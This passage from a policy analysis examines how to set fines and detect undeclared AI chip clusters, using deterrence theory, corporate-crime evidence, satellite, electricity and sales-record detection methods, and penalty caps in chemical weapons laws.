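The law should still give a company a reason to file after it has missed a deadline. If the company declares late, it pays the late-filing penalty L for certain and gives up the gain g from further concealment. If it stays silent, it keeps g but has a probability p of paying the fine for concealment. That fine must therefore exceed (g + L)/p, so punishing honest lateness harshly makes concealment harder to deter. If g is $200 million and p is 0.1, the minimum fine is $2 billion with no late-filing penalty, $2.01 billion with a penalty of $1 million, and $3 billion with a penalty of $100 million.

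The fine should also rise with the number of chips hidden. If hiding 20 chips and hiding 20,000 carry the same fine, a firm that has already hidden 20 has little reason to stop. Economists call the incentive not to commit a worse offence marginal deterrence. Arlen and Kraakman note that preserving it limits how severely a state can punish minor offences, because serious ones must carry harsher penalties.

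A fine based on harm becomes absurd for the worst outcomes the MIRI draft is meant to prevent. Suppose a hidden training run had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The expected harm would be $10 billion, so at p = 0.1 the fine would be $100 billion, the example firm's entire annual turnover. Scher and colleagues worry about human extinction, for which no fine would make sense or could be collected.

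Fines can still work when the harm is too large to measure, because the expected fine has to exceed only the firm's gain. A company that stands to make $200 million from a hidden cluster would be deterred by a 20% chance of a $2 billion fine, an expected fine of $400 million, however dangerous the cluster is. Fines fail when the gain is also too large to measure. Executives who believed that their hidden cluster would give them superintelligence before anyone else might accept any financial risk, and they might also expect the authority to be unable to punish them afterwards. The only useful enforcement against such executives is to find the cluster in time and shut it down.

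### Evidence from day-care centres and company fines

The best-known experiment on small fines took place in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini describe it in *A Fine is a Price* (1998), an early draft of a study published in 2000. They spent four weeks counting the parents who collected their children late. Six of the centres then fined parents 10 shekels (less than $3) per child for a delay of more than ten minutes, while the other four charged nothing. Over the twelve weeks of fines, lateness nearly doubled at the six centres. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *A Fine Is A Price*, a summary of the findings, lateness stayed high after the researchers removed the fine.

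Late parents were almost certain to be detected, since a teacher was waiting with the child, but the fine was small compared with the convenience of arriving late. Becker's model can explain why such a fine would deter few parents, but not why more of them came late. Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is that parents began to treat the teacher's extra time as something they could buy. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues call this explanation intuitively powerful and conducted a replication of the experiment.

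The effect may depend on the design of the fine. A French city that fined late parents at its municipal day-care centres had the opposite result after a year. The city had involved parents in planning the fine and justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort.

The experiment with fines for late parents is a reason to avoid a small flat fine for an undeclared cluster, although company lawyers probably feel less guilt about a missed deadline than parents do. A board that had regarded declaration as a legal duty might start to see a $10,000 fine as the price of privacy. The experiment is much weaker evidence about the effect of a $2 billion fine.

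Direct evidence on companies is plentiful but poor. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, searched 41 databases and other sources for studies of how laws, punishments and regulators affect corporate offending, and found 265 that qualified. Their average results for offending by companies are below, grouped by type of measure and study design. A positive number means less offending, and an interval that includes zero means the result could be due to chance. The group comparisons and correlations use different scales, so their sizes cannot be compared with each other.

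| Measure | Study design | Results averaged | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Group comparison | 5 | 0.021 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | Group comparison | 5 | 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation over time | 2 | −0.053 | −0.12 to 0.01 |
| Regulatory policy, including inspections | Group comparison | 8 | 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
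| Regulatory policy, including inspections | Correlation | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several measures combined | Correlation | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Punitive sanctions, the category that includes fines, had no consistent effect. Across individuals, companies and regions, 16 of the 25 averages in the review pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Studies with weaker designs tended to find stronger effects, which suggests that even these modest results may overstate the deterrent effect.

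Of the results, 47.8% concerned environmental offences, a fairly close parallel to undeclared compute because companies often report their own emissions and inspectors check them. When Simpson and colleagues separated the correlational studies of companies by type of offence, punitive sanctions were associated with significantly less environmental offending and regulatory policies with significantly more. The reviewers speculate that heavy regulation may provoke defiance. A simpler explanation is that inspectors visit the dirtiest plants most often and so find more violations there. The reviewers also note that official records include only discovered offences. A compute authority that hired more inspectors might similarly record more omissions in its first year even if fewer firms were hiding chips.

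These findings are weak evidence against very large fines. Simpson and colleagues observe that corporate offenders generally face a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm. Many of the penalties in these studies were therefore probably well below g/p, which is too low to deter under Becker's formula. Few studies have tested whether a fine above g/p would deter a company as rich as the example firm.

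Combining measures gave the most consistent results, with small but significant effects on both companies and individuals. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis by much the same team, used 80 results from 58 studies. Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) set out plans for an updated review. On the present evidence, a legislature would be unwise to cut inspections and rely on a higher fine, even though the two are interchangeable in the formula.

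## Whether enforcers can detect an undeclared cluster

A declaration that contains an error gives the authority somewhere to look. If the example firm reported 2,000 chips at a site that holds 20,000, an inspector could go to the declared address and count them. If the firm left the site out, the authority would have to search everywhere the chips might be. Arms-control specialists call the first task checking correctness and the second checking completeness. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies this distinction to AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates checks on declared computing from the search for hidden data centres.

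An error is much easier to catch at a known site, as the gas turbines at a Memphis data centre belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show. In early 2025 xAI applied to the county for a permit covering 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial photographs showing 35, and a later thermal image showed heat coming from 33 of them. The group needed little more than an aircraft and a camera, but it knew where to fly because xAI had never hidden the site.

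Omissions are easier to find when somebody else reports the same facts. The US Internal Revenue Service estimated that from 2014 to 2016 individuals misreported only 1% of wages and similar income, which employers report to the agency and withhold tax from. It put the rate at 6% for income that third parties reported fully but did not withhold tax from, 15% for income they reported only in part, and 55% for income they reported little or none of, such as a small business's takings. The agency's projections through 2022 still rely largely on those estimates.

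These are rates of misreporting, not of detection, and people who want to hide income may choose work that makes hiding it easy. Still, the gap between 1% and 55% is a strong reason for a compute authority to get reports from a third party, most obviously whoever sold the chips, rather than rely on operators' own forms.

### Matching sales records with declarations

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) count fewer than 20 fabrication plants that an authority would need to watch. They recommend tracking chips over searching for data centres, partly because more than 80% of the electricity used in data centres goes to computing other than AI, so a search would mostly find data centres used for other work.

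Public researchers have identified the owners of far more chips than they have located. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It had located facilities holding only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. A government could find more, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and had no power to demand records.

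Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

A company with a $100 billion turnover would almost certainly be among the named owners, but a public estimate of its total holdings would probably not reveal one missing cluster. If the example firm owned 500,000 chips, the 20,000 it left out would be 4% of them, which could easily be within the estimate's margin of error. An authority with the sellers' invoices and serial numbers could instead compare them with the declarations line by line, and 20,000 serial numbers without a declared address would be hard to miss.

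This works only while the records show who has the chips. They may not if a firm bought the chips second-hand, leased them, or acquired a company that owned them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), an American think tank, proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership for controlled AI chips. That would help with chips that leave the United States, but a sale between two American companies would probably need a separate rule.

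Chips sold before the law took effect are the hardest to match, because nobody had to keep the necessary records, but their number is fixed. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory into a monitored facility, the authority has to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began.

### Satellite images and building permits

A data centre's most distinctive feature from above is its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a site looks unusual.

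The smaller a cluster is, the more ordinary it looks. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with air-conditioning units of a type found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aerial photographs are sharper than satellite images and can show a building from the side, but they also show only the exterior.

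Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 MW are mostly visible and that detection falls sharply below that. This threshold is based on thin evidence from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to distinguish data centres from other buildings in satellite pictures. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites above 10 MW the sample contained, and they acknowledge that a single analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable size.

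Four misses are too few to measure precisely how well the classifier finds small data centres. A classifier that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The perfect score for large sites may also overstate the classifier's ability, because researchers can test it only on data centres they already know about, and those are unlikely to include well-hidden ones. The general pattern is more convincing than the exact figure of 10 MW because it agrees with what is known about cooling equipment.

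Satellite detection becomes unreliable for clusters smaller than 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is 625 times the MIRI draft's limit of 16. The example firm's cluster of 20,000 H100s is above that size. It would use about 20 MW on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, or 32 MW on Parshall's, which include cooling. Parshall estimates that it would need at least 4,000 square metres for the servers and another 1,000 for cooling equipment.

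A visible site can still go unnoticed. Epoch AI usually starts with news reports, rumours and existing databases, then uses satellite images and permits to confirm the details. In 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, the institute concedes that it will miss some obscure sites, and that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power. The example firm's cluster would be in that range. A classifier that scanned a whole country could find sites without such leads, but it would also flag other buildings, which someone would have to check.

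Once researchers have found a site, they can learn a lot about it from public sources. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry updated in September 2026, estimates that a site in Nebraska has computing capacity equivalent to 199,000 H100s and 237 MW of power for computing equipment. These estimates rely on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings, and data on which chips are available and how efficient they are. Epoch AI names Google as the owner of the chips but marks its identification of the user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. A declaration authority would need to establish which company operated the cluster before it could penalise anyone.

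Building permits can reveal a site before construction finishes, and may record its floor area, electrical equipment and cooling system. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post proposing methods modelled on anti-money-laundering checks, lists grid-connection requests, water use and job advertisements as other public clues. But the name on a permit may not reveal who owns the site. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes data-centre projects as famously secretive and notes that Meta used a company called Wildcat LLC for one of its own. The United States also has no public queue of planned data centres, as it does for power plants. A national authority could require permit applicants to name their parent company and state whether they will install AI chips, making the permit another third-party record.

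### Electricity records

AI chips use a lot of electricity and tend to run day and night, but researchers disagree about whether this is enough to find a small cluster. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider this too little to be a useful signal. Koopmanschap and Barten are also doubtful, and compare a 100-chip cluster, which draws about 100 kW, to the millions of medium-sized businesses with refrigeration, telecoms equipment or round-the-clock operations.

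Parshall, who examined customers' meters individually, is more optimistic. Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kW in normal use and 26 kW with cooling, roughly as much as 20 American households. A home using that much would stand out, which leaves about 21 million commercial and industrial meters to check. Only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average, so Koopmanschap and Barten's "millions" looks too high.

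The pattern of electricity use narrows the search further. Parshall uses the load factor, a customer's average consumption divided by its peak. A business that closes at night typically has a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster that never stops has one close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. In a computer model of the national building stock, almost none of the 492,000 buildings that large exceeded 0.9.

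If the proportion in the measured sample held for all 492,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 3,700 to visit, which is manageable for a national agency. But the sample was not designed to represent the whole country. Also, a cluster of 16 H100s on its own meter would average only 26 kW, below the 50 kW cut-off, so the result applies more directly to clusters of about 30 chips or more.

Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 such sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity flowing into parts of its network with the amounts recorded by customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This method would not reveal a cluster run by a rich company that pays its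 bills, because the company's meters would record all the electricity it used. A compute authority would have to recognise the cluster from the amount and timing of its consumption.

Sacramento's municipal utility identified customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, about a seventh of the load of a 16-chip cluster, and gave their details to police looking for cannabis growers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued over the practice. Parshall notes that American courts protect businesses less than homes against such searches, but a compute law would still need to specify which records the authority may collect and for what purpose.

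The authority might not need every customer's records, because utilities also measure the power on feeders, the lines that leave local substations. A feeder reading could point inspectors to a neighbourhood before they start requesting individual meter records. At one substation meter that Parshall examined, ordinary equipment caused daytime jumps of 30 to 53 kW, enough to mask a 26 kW cluster switching on. At night, though, the same cluster's jump was seven to eight times the background variation.

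More efficient chips will gradually weaken this evidence. According to Parshall, newer NVIDIA chips can provide 16 H100-equivalents using 18 kW, or 15 kW with liquid cooling. At those rates, the example firm's cluster would still draw between 19 and 23 MW, but a cluster at the declaration threshold would become harder to tell from an ordinary business.

### How many sites inspectors would have to visit

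Deliberate concealment makes clusters of every size harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out a hidden site of that size, or of 10,000, with full confidence. When images and electricity records no longer identify a particular building, the authority has to send people to look.

Parshall calculates how many inspections it might take to find an undeclared cluster in the United States. The main example is a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations spread across 131 concealed clusters of 16 chips each, with about 235,000 possible sites. If k of N possible sites contain a cluster and inspectors visit n sites at random, the chance of finding at least one cluster is about 1 − (1 − n/N)^k. Roughly 2,650 random visits a year would give a 95% chance of finding one within two years. For comparison, the Occupational Safety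 and Health Administration, which enforces American workplace safety law, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

This is encouraging for a treaty against secret training, since finding one of the 131 clusters could expose the rest, but much less so for a penalty on a firm that fails to declare just one. When k is 1, the formula reduces to n/N, so the same 5,300 visits over two years would find a single 16-chip cluster about 2% of the time. Even 30,000 visits a year would find it about 25% of the time.

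The table applies Parshall's estimates to one concealed cluster of each size. It assumes that inspectors choose sites at random, never visit the same site twice, and always recognise a cluster when they see one.

| Chips in the cluster | Power used | Possible sites in the United States | Visits for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26 kW | About 235,000 | About 223,000 |
| 2,048 | 3.3 MW | Fewer than 1,000 | About 660 |
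| 20,000 | 32 MW | About 50 | About 48 |

Inspectors could visit every possible site for the example firm's cluster in a few months. The cluster of 2,048 chips in the middle row is well below the 10 MW limit for satellite detection, but an American authority with access to electricity records could reduce the search to several hundred places and inspect nearly all of them.

These numbers depend on how well concealment works. In Parshall's worst case, the visits needed to uncover the 10²⁶ training run rise from about 2,650 a year to about 6,750. The analysis also covers only electricity from the public grid, and it assumes that declared data centres are inspected separately. It therefore doesn't cover an undeclared cluster inside a declared site, though inspectors would already know the site's location.

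Most authorities would choose sites by following a lead, such as a missing serial number, a flat electricity bill or a whistleblower's report, rather than at random. Combining methods raises the chance of success if each can catch what the others miss. Three independent methods that each find 40% of clusters would together find 78%. Koopmanschap and Barten argue for combining satellite images with electricity records, since a building that looks normal may still use an abnormal amount of power. But a company careful enough to defeat one method will probably have thought about the others, so the combined rate is likely to be lower than 78%.

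### What a regulator can demand and a foreign state can see

Most of these methods require permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts them into three groups: those a state can use with little or no access to the suspected country, those that need that country's approval, and those that rely on rules about the hardware itself. The difference between the first two groups matters less for an authority investigating a company in its own country, because it can get legal powers that no foreign government has.

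| Evidence | A national regulator | A foreign state |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Can order sellers and buyers within its jurisdiction to supply them | Has records from its own exporters, and otherwise depends on cooperation |
| Satellite images | Can buy or take them without the operator's consent | Can do the same |
| Aerial images | Can fly over the site, subject to aviation and privacy law | Needs access to the other state's airspace |
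| Electricity records | Can order utilities to supply them, subject to privacy law | Needs cooperation from the utility or its government |
| Building permits | Can require local authorities to share them | Can read those that local authorities publish |
| Inspections | Can enter with consent or under legal powers, often with a warrant | Needs the other state's agreement, usually through a treaty |

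In the United States, a regulator that meets resistance can ask a court for an administrative warrant to inspect a business for compliance with a regulation. The court can approve the inspection without evidence that the business has committed a crime if the regulator chose the site under a reasonable and neutral plan, so a list of buildings with unusual electricity use might well be enough. According to Parshall, about 85% of American commercial meters are smart meters that record consumption every hour or every 15 minutes, so most of the data for such a list already exists.

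Unless a treaty gives it other means, a foreign government must rely mainly on satellites and spies. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and public information less robust than the six main methods they recommend. Three of those methods rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The other three use security features in the chips or devices attached to the chips. These can show what known chips are doing, but an authority cannot attach a device to a chip it hasn't found. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to operations with thousands of chips, far above the MIRI threshold.

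Earlier arms-control talks show how hard it can be to agree on inspections. Before the 1963 nuclear test ban, American and Soviet negotiators disagreed about how many inspections each side should accept. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but an inspector could also be a spy. The final treaty did not ban underground tests. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, argues that each side's number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. It calls monitoring of computing resources "moderately transparent" because data centres and their power supplies are visible from outside, though this description fits a large data centre better than three servers in an office.

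A company is also less able to hide a cluster than a state is. It can't close its country's airspace, order the electricity utility to keep quiet, or put its chips on a military base. Scher and Thiergart mostly assume that the violator is a well-resourced government, and they think that looking for data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where developers are generally less capable and more law-abiding. Their pessimism about finding 5,000 chips therefore applies less to the example firm, provided its own government wants to find the cluster. A government that would rather protect a national champion could leave all of these powers unused, and other states would then have only satellite imagery to rely on.

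### Estimates of the detection probability

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the probability, p, that enforcers would detect a company's undeclared cluster. Several published figures look similar but measure something else.

The most prominent estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose Plan A imagines a deal between the United States and China to monitor AI chips. The group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that a Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% (80% confidence interval) of the world's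 AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence.

These estimates are shares of all chips, most of which are in giant data centres that nobody could hide. They give little indication of the chance of finding any one hard-to-find cluster. If authorities found 98.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's total, about 300,000 would still be missing, enough for 15 clusters like the example firm's if each chip counted as one H100-equivalent. The estimates also concern a government with a year to prepare, which should be harder to catch than a company.

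MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* calls it "highly unlikely" that anyone could hide a large operation spread across many sites. The paper gives no probability, and MIRI has an interest in showing that its proposed agreement is enforceable. An operation across many sites also gives inspectors many chances to find it, as Parshall's calculation shows, while a single cluster gives them one.

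Parshall comes closest to modelling p, but starts from a target probability of 95% and calculates how many inspections would be needed to reach it. Parshall treats the choice of target as largely political and thinks the target should rise if potential violators expect large benefits. Nobody has established how many inspections a compute authority would carry out, so the calculation can't yet be reversed to give p.

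The available evidence still supports a rough ranking. An authority with sales records, electricity data and powers of entry would probably have well over a 50% chance of finding 20,000 H100-equivalents in one place, even if the firm had tried to hide them. It could plausibly also find a few thousand chips, mainly through records and inspections, because satellite images become unreliable at that size. A cluster of a few dozen chips that nobody had tried to hide might show up in electricity data if the authority had the staff to follow up each lead. If the owner had hidden it, random inspections would have almost no chance of finding it.

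The authority must win its case as well as find the chips, so p, the example firm's chance of being fined, might be a good deal lower than the chance of discovery. If a hidden cluster near the declaration threshold had a 2% chance of being discovered, the fine would have to be at least 50 times the gain to deter concealment, and the owner of three servers could rarely pay that much.

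## Fixed penalties in chemical weapons legislation

The Chemical Weapons Convention already places many of the same obligations on chemical companies that a compute treaty would place on owners of AI chips. The convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons. Many of the substances used to make them also have ordinary industrial uses, so member states have to declare civilian plants as well as weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague collects the declarations and sends inspectors to check them.

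The strictest of the Convention's three lists of chemicals, Schedule 1, covers nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Industry often produces the chemicals on Schedule 3 in bulk. Member states must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of almost any other organic chemical, or 30 tonnes if it contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. According to the British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), states must report each year's activities within 90 days of the year's end, and their plans for the next year before it begins.

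The OPCW cannot fine a company, so the Convention relies on its members to do so. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004), an audit for the US Congress, explains that members must adopt comprehensive national laws that criminalize the prohibited activities. It found that by 2003, fewer than 40% of the 158 members had such laws.

Even the United States took more than two and a half years after ratifying the Convention to issue its first rules for companies. It ratified in April 1997, and Congress passed the Implementation Act in October 1998. The rules followed in December 1999, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006). On the MIRI draft's timetable for chips, ten registers would have been due before those rules existed.

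States also miss their own deadlines. By the end of 2024, 88 states had declared relevant facilities or activities for 2023, 20 of them late (OPCW, 2025). A state that depends on its companies for information can hardly file on time if they report late, so a compute law would need to set the companies' deadline some weeks before the state's.

### The American caps

The Implementation Act sets a fixed cap on the penalty for each type of breach. Under the U.S. Code, a company that wilfully fails to submit a report, keep a record or let officials copy one owes at most $5,000 per violation. The penalty for obstructing an inspection is up to $25,000, and each day of obstruction counts as a new violation. This daily rule does not cover missing reports, so the maximum penalty for a late report stays the same however long the delay.

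The government has adjusted these sums for inflation since 2016, but the original figures had by then lost value for almost 18 years. In August 2026 the caps were $9,624 for a missing report or record and $48,119 for each day of obstruction, according to *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The Commerce Department's version of the same rules still lists the 1998 amounts, but the State Department imposes the penalties, and its regulations list the higher amounts.

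If an American compute law copied these provisions, the example firm would pay at most $25,000 for its five missed filings at the original rate, or $48,120 at the current one. The higher sum is about 15 seconds of the firm's turnover, or the price of one and a half of its 20,000 chips. Even if the firm were certain to be caught, it would profit from any concealment worth more than $48,120. Deterring a $200 million gain at a detection probability of 0.1 would take a $2 billion fine, which at the current rate is the maximum penalty for about 208,000 missed filings.

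The authority could add charges for missing records. If the firm had also failed to keep the documents behind each declaration, it would have committed ten violations, with a combined maximum penalty of $96,240. This would make no practical difference to a company of that size.

The two caps also give firms an incentive to hide a cluster rather than declare it and obstruct inspectors. A firm that declares its cluster and then keeps inspectors out for 400 days could owe about $19.2 million, while a firm that never declares its cluster owes $48,120 for the same period. The second firm has probably done more to defeat inspection, because inspectors do not know there is anything to visit. A compute law with two caps should set the cap for failing to declare at least as high as the cap for obstruction.

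### From the notice of violation to the appeal

In chemical weapons cases, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security investigates and argues the government's side, but the Secretary of State issues the penalty. *Enforcement*, the part of the bureau's regulations that covers these cases, sets out the steps.

The Bureau may begin with a letter of intent to charge, which includes a draft of the charges and gives the company time to negotiate a settlement. If the Bureau and the company don't settle, the Bureau asks the Secretary of State to issue a Notice of Violation and Assessment, which describes each alleged violation and states the sum the government wants. The company has 15 days to request a hearing. If it does nothing, the proposed order becomes final once the Secretary signs it, and the company loses its right to appeal.

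An administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes within the executive branch, conducts the hearing. The judge can order witnesses to attend and companies to produce documents, and decides whether a violation more likely than not occurred. Hearings are normally closed to the public. The Secretary of State then has 30 days to change or cancel the judge's decision. After that, the company has another 30 days to appeal to a federal appeals court. A company that loses must pay within 30 days unless the order allows longer, and the government can deduct the penalty from money it owes the company.

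This is quick by the standards of corporate litigation, and settling makes it quicker. But the government still has to prove wilfulness, even for a civil penalty. A large company might spend more than $48,120 on lawyers in the first week, in which case it would be fighting to protect its reputation or avoid a precedent. The authority would then have to decide whether such a small penalty justified the cost of replying.

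When setting a penalty within the cap, the judge must consider the nature and gravity of the violation, the company's culpability, its earlier violations, its ability to pay, the penalty's effect on its business and whether it has an internal compliance programme. A small laboratory could use these factors to argue for a reduction, but the example firm's wealth could not raise the penalty above the cap. The list omits the company's gain and the chance of detection, which matter most in Becker's model, although judges may consider "such other matters as justice may require".

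### Why the caps may be low

The penalty for failing to file a report is modest partly because the Act does not treat this as the main offence. Developing or using a chemical weapon can lead to life imprisonment, or to the death penalty if someone dies. A court can also confiscate property used in the crime and replace the ordinary fine with one of up to twice the offender's gross profits. Because the Act punishes actual weapons work this severely, legislators may have seen a missing report mostly as a clerical failure.

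Most chemical companies probably also have little to gain from hiding a plant. They would avoid some paperwork and perhaps an inspection, but their products would sell for the same price. A fine of a few thousand dollars may therefore be enough to deter them, but the owner of a hidden cluster could gain much more.

Congress also worried that officials might disclose the information. An official who wilfully discloses a company's confidential declaration can go to prison for up to five years and forfeit property to the government, while a company that knowingly withholds the declaration faces a maximum of one year. Strong confidentiality reduces one of the main reasons companies have to withhold declarations. A compute law with the same protection could therefore use a somewhat smaller fine to deter a firm whose only concern is its trade secrets.

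### Prison, court orders and reputation

Anyone who knowingly breaks the reporting rules commits a crime, punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The prison term could deter an executive who would not notice a $48,120 penalty on the company, but prosecutors would have to prove that the executive knew about the omission.

The criminal fine could also be much larger than the civil penalty, because general American sentencing law allows a fine of up to twice the gain from an offence. The sentencing statute doesn't confine this rule to felonies, so it could apply here even though a crime with a one-year maximum sentence is a misdemeanour. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions fines based on gain or loss only in a footnote about felonies. If the example firm had gained $200 million, the maximum fine would be $400 million, which would deter the firm only if its chance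 of being convicted and fined the full amount was above 50%. Prosecutors would also have to prove the gain, probably to a jury.

Court orders are more useful once the government knows about a site. The U.S. Code lets federal district courts restrain violations of the reporting and inspection rules and compel any action that the Act or the Convention requires. Without this power, the example firm could treat the fine as a price, refusing to declare its cluster even after being found out and paying $9,624 every 90 days, or about $39,000 a year. If a court ordered the firm to declare the cluster, further refusal would be contempt of court, for which a judge can impose much heavier sanctions.

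Inspections deter companies less than they seem to. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that they are required when a company's declared activity exceeds certain quantities, and that their first purpose is to check the accuracy of declarations. British guidance from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero also describes a deterrent purpose, but routine inspectors choose from a list of declared sites, which leaves out any plant its owner has hidden. The Convention also lets a member demand a challenge inspection of an undeclared site in another country, but that member must first have a reason to suspect the site.

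Inspections of declared plants are also infrequent. By 2003 the OPCW had visited 351 of the 968 commercial sites that made chemicals on the Convention's lists, or 36%, according to GAO.

Bad publicity may worry a company more than the penalty does. The Bureau must publish its notices, settlements and final orders, even though the hearings are closed. Appearing on a public list of chemical weapons violations could embarrass a chemical company and might concern its customers. For an AI company, an official finding that it had concealed a cluster could endanger government contracts or frighten investors. The size of this effect is unknown, and like a fine, it depends on detection. It would also be weaker if the public saw missing declarations as a technicality, and a $48,120 penalty would encourage that view.

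### British, Singaporean and nuclear rules

Under Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, the government can send anyone a notice requiring information that it reasonably believes it needs for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Anyone who fails to comply "without reasonable excuse" commits an offence. The Act caps the fine in the lower courts but sets no maximum for cases tried in a higher court. A knowingly false answer can also bring up to two years in prison.

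This would work better for the example firm than the American rule. Prosecutors would not have to prove wilfulness, and English courts must consider an offender's finances when they set a fine, so a company with $100 billion in turnover could face a fine large enough to matter to it. But nobody could know the amount in advance, and the government would need a criminal conviction to collect it.

A system of notices works only if the government knows whom to write to. The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* deals with this by allowing regulations that require people of a specified description to identify themselves. The government must publicise these regulations in a way likely to reach those affected, and anyone who ignores them without reasonable excuse commits an offence. A compute law could similarly require everyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents to come forward, and the government could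 then send each of them a detailed questionnaire.

Britain also collects information from companies below the Convention's thresholds. It sets no minimum quantity for reporting chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3, and in 2025 it received such reports from 253 organisations. The government passes the data on only as national totals. A similar rule for compute would give owners less reason to split a cluster, because an owner with hundreds of sets of 16 chips would still have to report them to its own government.

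Singapore also requires a licence to use listed chemicals. The Law Revision Commission's revised *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2000* has separate sections on these licences, forfeiture, information and records, and false statements. Singapore Customs' *Annual Declaration for Past Activities* makes licence holders responsible for accurate and timely declarations. If a compute law worked this way, running an unlicensed cluster would itself be a breach, and the example firm might lose its right to operate the chips it had declared, which it would fear more than any of the American caps. Malaysia relies on an ordinary offence instead. The NACWC, its national authority for the Convention, warns companies that failing to submit an annual declaration breaks the country's 2005 act.

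The United States set higher penalties in its similar rules for nuclear declarations. The Additional Protocol, which took effect there in 2009, requires the government to give the International Atomic Energy Agency information about more of its civil nuclear activities. The reporting rules for companies also penalise only wilful breaches. According to a 2024 copy on CustomsMobile, they cap the penalty for either type of breach at $25,000, and only the penalty for obstruction accrues daily. The maximum prison term is five years.

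| Law | Breach | What the government must prove | Highest fine or civil penalty | Longest prison term | The example firm's five filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical weapons rules | Missing report or record | Wilfulness | $9,624 per violation | One year, if knowing | $48,120 |
| US chemical weapons rules | Obstructing an inspection | Wilfulness | $48,119 per day | One year, if knowing | Not applicable |
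| US Additional Protocol rules | Missing report or record | Wilfulness | $25,000 per violation | Five years | $125,000 |
| British chemical weapons act | Failure to answer a notice | No answer and no reasonable excuse | No maximum in higher courts | None | No fixed maximum |
| British chemical weapons act | False answer to a notice | Knowledge | No maximum in higher courts | Two years | Not applicable |

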